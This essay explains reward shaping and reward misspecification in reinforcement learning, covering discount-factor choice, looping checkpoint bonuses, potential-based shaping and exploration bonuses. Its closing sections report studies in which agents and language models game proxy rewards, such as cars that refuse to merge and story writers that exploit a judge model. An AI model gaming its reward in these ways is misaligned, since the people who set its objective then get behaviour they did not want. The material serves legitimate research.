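The best evidence that an agent's optimal goal gradually approaches the designer's objective concerns the discount factor. Sorg mentions in a footnote that choosing a discount factor is another way to design an agent's goal.

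In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) looked for the discount factor that best serves an agent whose model comes from limited data. They found that the agent often does better if it is more short-sighted than its designer, even with unlimited computation, because this reduces overfitting, in which a learner mistakes chance patterns in its data for real ones.

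Suppose the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate where its actions lead. At a discount factor of 0, it takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so errors in its model make no difference. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be the best one under some model, so there are more wrong policies that an inaccurate model could lead the agent to choose. With A actions and S states, the number of policies that could be best grows from 1 to at least A^(S−2), provided there are no ties for the largest immediate reward and some states offer more than others. For two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

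Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the agent loses by following its own plan instead of the best policy. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, γ₀ the designer's and Rmax the largest possible reward. Let n be the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and N the number of policies that could be best at γ. With probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ Rmax(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

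The part before the plus sign is the loss from being short-sighted, and it disappears when the agent's discount factor, γ, matches the designer's. The rest is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulates. With little data, the bound is lowest at a small γ. With more data, the γ that minimizes the bound moves towards the designer's discount factor.

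The researchers then tested 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. The designer's discount factor was 0.99, and the agent had between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour to learn from. The best discount factor for the agent rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual environment, but the average stayed below about 0.65. A common rule of thumb puts the planning horizon at 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. By that rule, the agent did best on average when it planned no more than about three steps ahead, compared with the designer's horizon of 100 steps.

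Here the best goal does approach the designer's as the agent improves, and the two should match with unlimited data. The result covers only the discount factor and tiny environments, and even the agents with the most data were far from having unlimited data. It also supports the idea that a goal that suits a weak agent can hold back a strong one. A fixed discount factor of 0.3 led to relatively large losses when data was plentiful, as did 0.99 when data was scarce.

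Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many sequences of actions from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. On the RockSample benchmark, their agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. The best planning depth increased as that number rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000, but in all three cases an intermediate depth beat the greatest depth they tried. Looking further ahead helps only if the agent's estimates are good enough to support it.

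### More search

In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) tested designed rewards on 25 Atari games. The planner simulated 100 sequences of up to 100 frames before each decision. A neural network calculated a bonus for each action from the screen image, and the planner added this bonus to the change in the game score. Training adjusted only the bonus and left the planner unchanged. The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 games, and in four of them the score rose more than tenfold.

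Running the network increased the time per decision from 200 milliseconds to about 300. To test whether more search would have been a better use of that time, the researchers doubled either the search depth or the number of sequences for a planner without the bonus. Both changes made it slightly slower than the planner with the bonus, which still did better in 15 of the 18 games that the bonus had improved. The table shows four of those 18 games, using the better result from the two kinds of doubling.

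| Game | Plain search | Doubled search | Plain search with learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 826,785 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 47,599 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 746 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 60,353 |

In Q*Bert, the player hops around a pyramid and can fall off the edge. The game takes many steps to register a fall as a lost life, so a limited search can miss the danger. The learned bonus penalised the fatal hop immediately. Guo and colleagues note that a search with enough depth and enough sequences could in principle find such consequences without the bonus, so the bonus substitutes for more search.

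The bonus replaces much more search in some games than in others. Doubling the search recovered about two thirds of the bonus's advantage in Breakout but only 1.5% in StarGunner, and in Asterix it raised the score more than the bonus did. The researchers left out games such as Pong and Boxing, where plain search already achieves the highest possible score and no bonus could help.

These figures do not show how the gain changes as search grows, because Guo and colleagues trained and tested each bonus only with the smaller search. A bonus trained for the larger search might have improved its results too. To measure the trend, they would have had to train a new bonus for each amount of search. They also did not compare networks of different sizes, which would be closer to how developers make language models more capable.

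Bratman and colleagues varied the amount of computing and counted the computing used to find the reward. One agent spent part of its time on each decision improving its reward, while the other spent all of it planning with the designer's objective. In a small corridor world, the agent that improved its reward did better when both had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the agent that only planned did better, and at a planning depth of 11 it acted optimally.

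The threshold was higher in harder problems. In a larger grid, where both agents used tree search with a correct model, it was about 8 milliseconds. When the agents had to learn the model themselves, the agent that adjusted its reward did better at every time limit tested, partly because the rewards it chose encouraged exploration, which helped it learn the model faster.

The largest test was the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on a standard board. At the largest search setting, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per move, but agents that did so still scored higher against a fixed opponent than plain agents given the same time. In the small corridor world, a better reward was no longer worth finding once agents had a fraction of a millisecond per move, but in Othello it was still worth finding at tens of milliseconds. The gain therefore need not shrink as an agent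 becomes much stronger, if its designer keeps giving it harder problems.

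## Which added rewards fade with learning, and which become liabilities?

In the experiments so far, researchers searched for a new best reward at each level of ability. In practice, a designer often writes one bonus and keeps it as the agent improves, so it matters what the bonus does once the agent no longer needs it. Some bonuses cancel out over time or shrink as the agent gains experience. Others keep adding reward at the same rate, and a strong agent may get more reward from collecting them than from finishing the task.

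### A checkpoint in a corridor

An agent starts on square 0 of a corridor of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, and moves one square left or right at each step. Moving left from square 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching square 6 is worth 10 to the designer and ends the episode. To help the agent find its way, the designer adds a reward of 1 each time it enters a checkpoint on square 3. The discount factor is 0.95. Before each step, the agent finds the best plan within its planning depth, choosing at random between plans that look equally good, and then takes the first step of that plan.

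Without the checkpoint reward, an agent needs a planning depth of 6 to see the goal from the start. A shallower planner wanders until the goal comes within range.

With the checkpoint reward, a depth-3 planner's search reaches the checkpoint from the start, so the planner walks to it. From there the goal is three steps away and worth 10 × 0.95² = 9.03. Stepping off the checkpoint and back on is worth 0.95, so the planner continues to the goal.

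A depth-4 planner also sets out from the checkpoint towards the goal. On square 4 it compares two plans:

continue to the goal: 10 × 0.95 = 9.50

go back to the checkpoint, then to the goal: 1 + 10 × 0.95³ = 9.57

It turns back to the checkpoint, sets out for the goal again, and turns back again on square 4. It never reaches the goal, though it always plans to do so after one more visit to the checkpoint.

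Deeper planners do no better. The only way to the goal is through square 4, and from there an extra visit to the checkpoint always looks better than going straight on. For an agent with unlimited planning depth, the best plan is to circle forever, which is worth 0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + …, or 9.74, from the checkpoint, compared with 9.03 for the goal.

| Planning depth | Objective only | With the checkpoint reward |
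|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wanders until it is next to the goal | Circles for ever |
| 2 | Wanders until the goal is two steps away | Reaches the goal after less wandering |
| 3 | Wanders until the goal is three steps away | Walks straight to the goal |
| 4 or 5 | Wanders until the goal is in range | Circles for ever |
| 6 or more | Walks straight to the goal | Circles for ever |

The depth-1 planner gets stuck because its one-step search from square 4 reaches the checkpoint but not the goal. So even in this small example, the bonus doesn't simply help weak agents and harm strong ones.

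Whether the checkpoint traps an agent also depends on the size of the bonus. If the checkpoint gives a reward of c, an agent on square 4 turns back when c is more than 10γ(1 − γ²). At a discount factor of 0.95 that limit is 0.926, so a checkpoint reward of 0.9 would have guided the depth-3 planner just as well without trapping agents that plan far enough ahead to reach the goal. At 0.99 the limit drops to 0.197, and it approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. A bonus that is safe for one agent can therefore trap another that gives more weight to future rewards.

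### The bicycle that rode in circles

The bicycle agent mentioned earlier fell into a similar loop. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned reward whenever it rode towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a line of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 3 − 2 = 1, so an agent that repeats them long enough can collect more than the goal's reward. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the same pair of steps loses 2, which removes the incentive to loop.

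A rider has to stay upright to complete a circle, so this failure required some skill. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) provides better evidence that a bonus can help an agent early in training and harm it later. The paper uses Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to build momentum by first climbing the opposite slope. The objective is −1 per step, and each episode lasts at most 200 steps.

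An added reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, in either direction, helped the agent get further up the slopes early in training. Later, the agent's growing skill made the same reward a liability. The agent learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the episode and stopped the rewards. These results were averages over ten training runs.

### How much can a bonus cost?

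There is a simple limit on the damage. Let J(π) be a policy's expected score on the objective and B(π) the total bonus it can expect to collect, discounted in the same way. Let π* be the best policy for the objective, and let π̂ be the policy of an agent that perfectly maximises the objective plus the bonus. Since π̂ is the best policy for the sum, it scores at least as well on the sum as π* does:

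J(π̂) + B(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + B(π*)

Rearranging gives the loss on the objective:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ B(π̂) − B(π*)

The agent can lose at most the extra bonus it collects by departing from the best policy. In the corridor, counting from the start, an agent that circles forever collects 9.26 in bonuses and one that walks straight to the goal collects 0.90, so the loss can be at most 8.35. The actual loss is 7.74, the whole discounted value of the goal.

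A bonus is therefore safe if no policy can collect more of it than the best policy does. Suppose the checkpoint gave its bonus only on the first visit. An agent walking straight to the goal would already collect the bonus as early as possible, so circling would add nothing and the loss would be zero. The agent would have to remember whether it had visited the checkpoint to know which reward to expect.

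Agents that maximise imperfectly need one more term. If an agent falls η short of the best possible score on the objective plus the bonus, its loss on the objective is at most

η + B(π) − B(π*)

where π is now the policy that the agent actually follows. A bonus can help a weak agent by making η much smaller than the agent's shortfall without it. As the agent improves, both shortfalls can shrink towards zero, and then there is little benefit left to offset the cost of chasing the bonus. That is the case for expecting a fixed bonus to become a liability. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the harmless checkpoint reward of 0.9 shows that a lasting bonus need not cost anything.

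### Rewards that cancel out

The most reliable way to remove such loops is to charge the agent for leaving a good position as well as paying it for arriving. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over the agent's life, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

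The potential of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the part that depends on the final state vanishes as T grows. In tasks that end, the designer can remove it by setting the final state's potential to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. In the limit on harm, B(π̂) and B(π*) are therefore equal and the loss is zero. In a set of slides, Klassen derives the same result from the equation that defines optimal values, and adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

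Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the converse more concretely: for any such reward, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy.

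Under the converse, other bonuses can still be harmless in some environments. The checkpoint reward of 0.9, for example, is not potential-based but leaves the best policy unchanged in the corridor at a discount factor of 0.95. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

The corridor's added reward can be fixed by setting each square's potential to its number, except at the goal, where the potential is 0. Stepping from the checkpoint to square 4 then earns 0.95 × 4 − 3 = 0.80, and stepping back earns 0.95 × 3 − 4 = −1.15. With the second step discounted, each lap adds up to −0.29. From the checkpoint, circling forever is worth −3 and walking to the goal is worth 6.03, a difference of 9.03, the same as with the objective alone. Because the potential rises at every step before the goal, a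 planner of any depth, even 1, walks straight there.

A careless choice of potential can still keep a limited agent from reaching the goal. Suppose the designer gives the checkpoint a potential of 1 and every other square 0. A depth-4 planner adds up only four steps of reward, so the potential of the last square stays in the total, and the planner tries to be on the checkpoint exactly four steps from now. The checkpoint is three steps from the start, so the only plan that ends there starts with a wasted move into the end wall. The agent then plans again from the same square and wastes another move, so it never leaves. An agent with enough depth to see the goal would walk straight to it.

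The theorem's guarantee covers agents that maximise the whole sum of rewards. For a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, potential-based shaping amounts to scoring the state where each plan ends, much as a chess program scores the position where it stops searching. Sorg notes that designers usually derive shaping rewards from the environment and the objective without considering the agent, and shows that even the best shaping reward is suboptimal for some agents. In his experiments, rewards designed for a particular planner worked better than scoring only the ends of its plans.

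### A head start that learning overwrites

For many learning agents, potential-based shaping has the same effect as setting their initial expectations. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves this for Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves this estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best next action.

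Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the original reward but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. When they have the same experience, the error that the learner with shaping tries to correct is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other learner's estimates already contain the potentials, so its error is the same. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount at every step. Their estimates for a given state always differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action has the highest estimate. The two learners behave identically under any of the usual rules for choosing actions.

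On this account, the shaping reward is a first guess about how good each state is. A good guess leaves the agent less to learn, and experience eventually corrects a bad one. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true optimal value of each state, because the agent then has nothing left to learn about state values. In a grid where attempted moves succeeded about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues approximated this value as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

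An agent can take a long time to correct bad initial estimates through experience. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where an agent must find a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, optimistic estimates keep this time polynomial.

The guarantee also limits how much shaping can do for other kinds of agent. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, by making actions that led to high returns more likely. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the average update of these methods unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues turned their distance bonus into a potential. The agent no longer learned to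 avoid the goal, but the shaping didn't help it learn either. They suggest this was because the shaping penalized the car each time it rolled back down, which it has to do to build momentum.

### Rewards that experience uses up

An exploration bonus can help at the start and then fade as there is less left to explore. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman proposed a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state and β sets the bonus's size. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed a smaller one, β/(1 + n). With β = 1, an agent that tries the same action 10,000 times in the same state collects a total of about 200 from Strehl and Littman's bonus and about 9 from Kolter and Ng's. A constant bonus of 1 would have totaled 10,000.

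If the reward for the nth entry to the corridor's checkpoint is 1/√n, the reward for the second entry is only 0.71. This is below the limit of 0.926, so planners with a depth of 4 or more visit the checkpoint once and continue to the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, a depth-4 planner enters the checkpoint 25 times before it moves on.

The limit on harm shows how quickly the danger passes. Once the agent has tried every action in every state at least N times, no future payment exceeds β/√N, so from then on a perfect maximiser can lose at most

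β / ((1 − γ)√N)

With β = 1, γ = 0.95 and N = 10,000, this is 0.2.

Sorg derived a similar bonus for an agent that assigns a probability to each possible version of its environment. The ideal agent would consider how every action might change its beliefs, but that takes too much computation. Sorg's agent plans with a simpler model, and a bonus makes up for the planning it leaves out. The bonus is proportional to the variance of the agent's beliefs, which is high where it is unsure. Sorg proves that this agent explores efficiently. As it gathers evidence, the variance falls and so does the bonus.

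Lidayan and colleagues connect these fading bonuses to potential-based shaping. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced during training, written h, so that the added reward at step t is

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

One example is a potential that counts the different states the agent has visited so far. This count never falls, and in a finite environment it has an upper limit. For potentials with both properties, the researchers prove that after enough training, the best policy for the combined reward is almost as good as the best policy for the objective. Within an episode, the added rewards telescope, leaving only a term that depends on the potential at the end. Since the potential cannot exceed its limit, eventually no policy can raise it enough to matter.

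One experiment used 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 at every pull while the others gave nothing. The added reward came from a potential equal to the number of different levers tried, which led the agent to try more of them. Once the agent had tried most of the levers, the added reward settled to a constant and the agent pulled the right lever every time.

They compared this with a bonus for variety, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices and is zero if the agent always pulls the same lever. This bonus never ran out, and the agent kept switching between the lever that gave a reward and levers that did not.

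A rough calculation shows why. An agent that has settled on the right lever gives up 10 by pulling a different one once. But one different pull among ten raises the bonus by about 3.3 per step (using natural logarithms) for the next ten steps, which is worth about 21 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.9.

In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues based the potential on the furthest distance from the bottom that the car had reached in training, smoothed to reduce the effect of lucky runs. The agent was no longer penalized for rolling back down, and it got no bonus for returning to a height it had already mastered. It learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus, and did not later avoid it.

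Some exploration bonuses fade only in predictable environments. A common one rewards the agent when it fails to predict what it will see next, so the bonus shrinks as the agent's predictions improve. But if the environment contains a television that switches channels at random, the agent can never learn to predict it and may watch it forever. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for improving on its model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching random channels cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely.

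### Rewards that never run out

Sorg's recency reward never fades, because an action becomes rewarding again when the agent hasn't taken it for a while. This helps the forgetful agent in the hidden-worm corridors, which has to keep searching throughout its lifetime. A count-based bonus would fade after enough visits to each corridor, and the agent would probably get stuck again.

Sorg credits Richard Sutton with a similar idea from 1990. Sutton's agent wrongly assumed that its environment never changed, so he gave it a reward that kept it exploring. In both cases the bonus stays useful as long as the agent has the limitation. If the designer gave the agent a memory or a better model, the same reward would become a distraction. The best reward for the hidden worm put far more weight on recency than on eating, so even an agent that could remember where it had looked might spend much of its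 time on neglected actions instead of looking for worms.

Ignorance about a fixed environment is temporary, so a bonus for overcoming it should be temporary too. Making the bonus permanent produces the oscillating lever-puller.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how bad the outcome can be. The agent usually waits a long time in a common state before it can move to an intermediate state, with a reward of −1. From there it can move to a final state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. The designer cares about the average reward per step.

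Suppose the designer also rewards progress by giving the agent M/20 in the intermediate state instead of −1. If the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns M + M/20, or about M/97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 per step, so the agent's best policy is to stay there. Under that policy, the designer's true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

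Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. A state's value is the reward an agent can expect from that point on, so a state that leads to a large reward has a high value even if it gives no reward itself. If the designer's reward function includes any fixed fraction of each state's value, however small, the agent ends up in the intermediate state whenever M is large enough and leaving the common state is slow enough. They expect the same problem wherever the states that matter are hard to revisit and the states leading to them are easy to revisit. The corridor fits because the goal ends the episode, while the agent can enter the checkpoint repeatedly.

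Klassen recommends using the values of states as potentials. Rewarding the agent with a state's value every time it is in that state can be disastrous, whereas rewarding it with the discounted change in value leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer can give the agent the same information in both cases, and the difference is whether the agent can collect the reward repeatedly.

### Reducing, constraining and reweighting a bonus

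If a bonus does not fade on its own, the designer can multiply it by a weight w that falls during training. A perfect maximiser's loss is then at most w times the extra bonus it collects, so the possible harm falls with the weight. The weight doesn't have to reach zero. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.95, planners that can see the goal stop looping once w falls below 0.926.

Whether the designer should remove the checkpoint bonus completely depends on what limits the agent. An agent that has learned the route can find the goal without the bonus, but a depth-3 planner that learns nothing would go back to wandering. A small permanent bonus is better for that planner. Even 0.1 is enough to guide it, and would trap deeper planners only at discount factors above about 0.995. In noisier environments, an agent might fail to notice such a small reward.

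A schedule also reduces the bonus according to elapsed time, so it may remove the bonus before the agent has learned enough. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a thesis by Devidze (2024), develops a method in which an expert adapts the rewards to the agent's current policy.

Changing rewards during training raises theoretical problems of its own. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods. The classic guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes that the potentials stay fixed. Later work extends it to potentials that change, and the telescoping argument shows how. If the designer uses each state's potential at the moment the agent is there, the terms still cancel:

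F = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

Lidayan and colleagues object that an early proof of this extension left out tasks divided into episodes. In these tasks, a potential left over at the end of an episode can still favour one policy over another.

Bahrpeyma finds that theory gives little direct guidance on how changing rewards interact with neural networks or with replay, in which an agent learns again from stored experience. That experience can carry an outdated bonus unless the designer stores the bonus separately from the objective. The question matters more now that language models write and revise reward code during training. Bahrpeyma also describes work from 2026 in which models that process images and text help update the potentials.

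Another approach is to let the agent pursue the bonus only if its score on the objective doesn't suffer. Chen and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). In outline, the agent solves

maximise J(π) + B(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π₀)

where π₀ is the policy that the same agent learns from the objective alone. In the corridor, a beginner that cannot find the goal by itself has J(π₀) = 0, so the constraint allows it to follow the bonus freely. Once the agent can reach the goal unaided, the constraint rules out circling. The protection therefore tightens as the agent improves, without a schedule. The price is that the agent has to learn and evaluate π₀ as well, and the constraint protects it only as far as that comparison is accurate.

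Gupta and colleagues let an algorithm choose the weight of the designer's auxiliary reward. At the inner level, an agent learns from a combination of the objective, the auxiliary reward and an extra term that the algorithm can adjust. At the outer level, the algorithm changes the combination to improve the agent's score on the objective alone. If the auxiliary reward lowers that score, the algorithm can set its weight to zero. This is Sorg's optimal reward problem with a particular set of candidate rewards, and Gupta and colleagues cite Singh and his co-authors as their inspiration.

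Gupta and colleagues tested the method on tasks ranging from small examples to control problems with many variables, using both helpful and harmful auxiliary rewards. They report that it consistently produced high-performing agents, even when the auxiliary reward was badly specified. The method can also correct for flaws in the learning algorithm. Some popular policy-gradient methods handle discounting inconsistently, which makes their updates slightly wrong. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable reward and discount factor can reproduce the correct update.

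Many combinations may lead to equally good behaviour, including one that leaves out the auxiliary reward, so the method's outer level also favours a low discount factor for the agent. This selects rewards that can guide even a short-sighted agent's next action. With a strong planner, the algorithm could therefore settle on a reward quite unlike the objective, even though the objective would have worked just as well.

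## Do more capable agents exploit reward errors more?

The remedies for a harmful bonus all require scoring the agent's behaviour on the objective, which a designer who has only a proxy reward can't do. If a more capable agent finds more ways to earn proxy reward without serving the objective, improving the agent can make its behaviour worse while its reward goes up.

In experiments so far that train agents of different sizes on the same faulty reward, the larger agents often exploit it more, but there are clear exceptions. Among commercial language models, capability alone predicts little about how often a model cheats, and models that solve about the same share of tasks can differ widely.

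### Cars that never merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, the public response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they chose objectives, which they call true rewards. Across the four environments, they wrote nine proxies that differed from these objectives. The proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, measured a related quantity instead of the intended one, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment.

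The main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In some environments, the experiments also varied how long the agent trained, how finely it could control its actions or how accurately it could observe its surroundings. As the networks grew, the score on the designer's objective fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly because the agent's behaviour changed at a particular network size.

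One of the sudden changes happened in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp. The objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

The proxy, average speed, can be higher when a car doesn't merge. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays where it is and the others drive at 20, the average is 19, although the waiting car never arrives. Pan and colleagues sorted 23 agents of different sizes from this experiment and classed 7 as problematic. The agent they chose as a trusted reference had a single hidden layer of four units.

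In this case the proxy and the objective were negatively correlated, so a careful designer might have caught the mistake. In most of the other cases they were positively correlated across an agent's runs, and some agents still exploited the difference between them. A designer therefore can't show that a proxy is safe by checking that it tracks the objective during ordinary behaviour.

Some of the five failures are less convincing than others. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their objective also includes the political cost of acting before the public can see an outbreak. In the insulin simulation, larger networks did more to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which counted as a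 failure because the objective was the expected cost of treatment. Many doctors would prefer the larger network's plan. In both cases, larger agents pursued the proxy more thoroughly, but the harm this does depends on what the proxy left out.

Greater capability sometimes does no harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the objective was the ordinary game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. It isn't one of the five that failed as networks grew, but training an agent on it for longer lowered the score on the objective. So the effect of greater capability can depend on which kind the designer increases.

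In their experiment on action control, Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent adjust its acceleration more finely. It earned about as much proxy reward as before, but its score on the objective fell. The extra precision had made new behaviours possible that scored just as well on the proxy but worse on the objective.

### Why a safe proxy is hard to find

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that raising the proxy will never lower the objective. They call the two rewards hackable if there are available policies π and π′ for which

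J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_objective(π) > J_objective(π′)

where J is the expected return under each reward. In other words, the proxy prefers π′ and the objective prefers π. A proxy is safe under every degree of optimisation only if no such pair exists.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because a plan that scores higher than another on this proxy always leaves at least as many rooms clean.

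The two-room proxy stops being safe if the robot can also clean a room only some of the time, even though neither reward changes. If the robot cleans only the attic, every other day, it averages 0.5 a day on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it averages 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though the second is better for the owner.

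The general result works the same way. An agent's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and the reward function supplies the weights. If the agent can vary those frequencies smoothly, and the proxy's weights differ from the objective's in a way that affects the ranking of policies, then some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including policies that choose at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the objective does, as potential-based shaping normally does, or if it is a constant reward, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. This remains true when only policies that score well on the proxy are considered.

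For any finite set of policies, a safe and useful proxy always exists. This helps explain why a proxy can work for a weak agent and fail for a strong one. An agent with finer control or a larger network can carry out more policies, and adding policies to the set can create new disagreements between the proxy and the designer's objective but can't remove existing ones.

However, the definition is so strict that a single disagreement makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead an agent to it. By this standard, Pan and colleagues' harmless proxies were almost certainly hackable too. The theorem shows that designers can rarely rule out harm in advance, but not how often harm will occur or whether it grows with capability.

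### Optimising against a model of human preferences

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against these predictions. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the objective. They then used its comparisons of answers to train smaller reward models, which served as proxies for that objective.

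As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose for a while and then fell, even though the proxy score continued to rise. They tracked this against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the ones it gave at the start. One method of optimising is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy rates highest. For that method, the change in gold score was close to

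R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors reduce that benefit. With the best-of-n method, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could move further before the gold score fell.

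Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model exploited the proxy no faster than a smaller one, although they had expected it to. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same small reward model. The larger model started with a higher gold score and had less to gain. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was also almost the same. A repeat with a much larger reward model gave similar results.

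One explanation they offer is that this kind of training may mostly shift probability among answers the model would already have given. A larger model would then start with better answers without searching any harder for the proxy's mistakes. However, they tested only two model sizes, and they warn against extrapolating to models that can manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a larger effect of agent size in one of two conditions. They trained language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. The reward came from a judge model that picked the better of two attempts and had 4 billion parameters throughout. For the objective, they used a still larger judge that they had trained on Reddit users' votes.

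When that judge reasoned before its verdict, larger writers peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter model reached its best score near step 130 and the 4-billion model near step 320, while the two smaller models were still close to their best at the end of about 460 steps. The largest model still had the highest peak. When the judge gave a verdict without reasoning, larger writers simply scored higher. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their data can't confirm this.

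These results are hard to compare with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured progress by distance from the starting model instead of by training steps. A larger model that learns faster could peak at an earlier step but at the same distance. This may not fully explain the difference, though, because the larger model in the 2022 experiment moved a shorter distance in the same number of steps.

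The larger judge may also be a poor stand-in for the objective. In one run with the judge that didn't reason, 94% of the stories from the writer's best checkpoint began with the same line, yet the larger judge rated them highly. A writer may therefore have learned to score well with both judges without writing stories that readers would consider better.

### Training on tests with gaps in them

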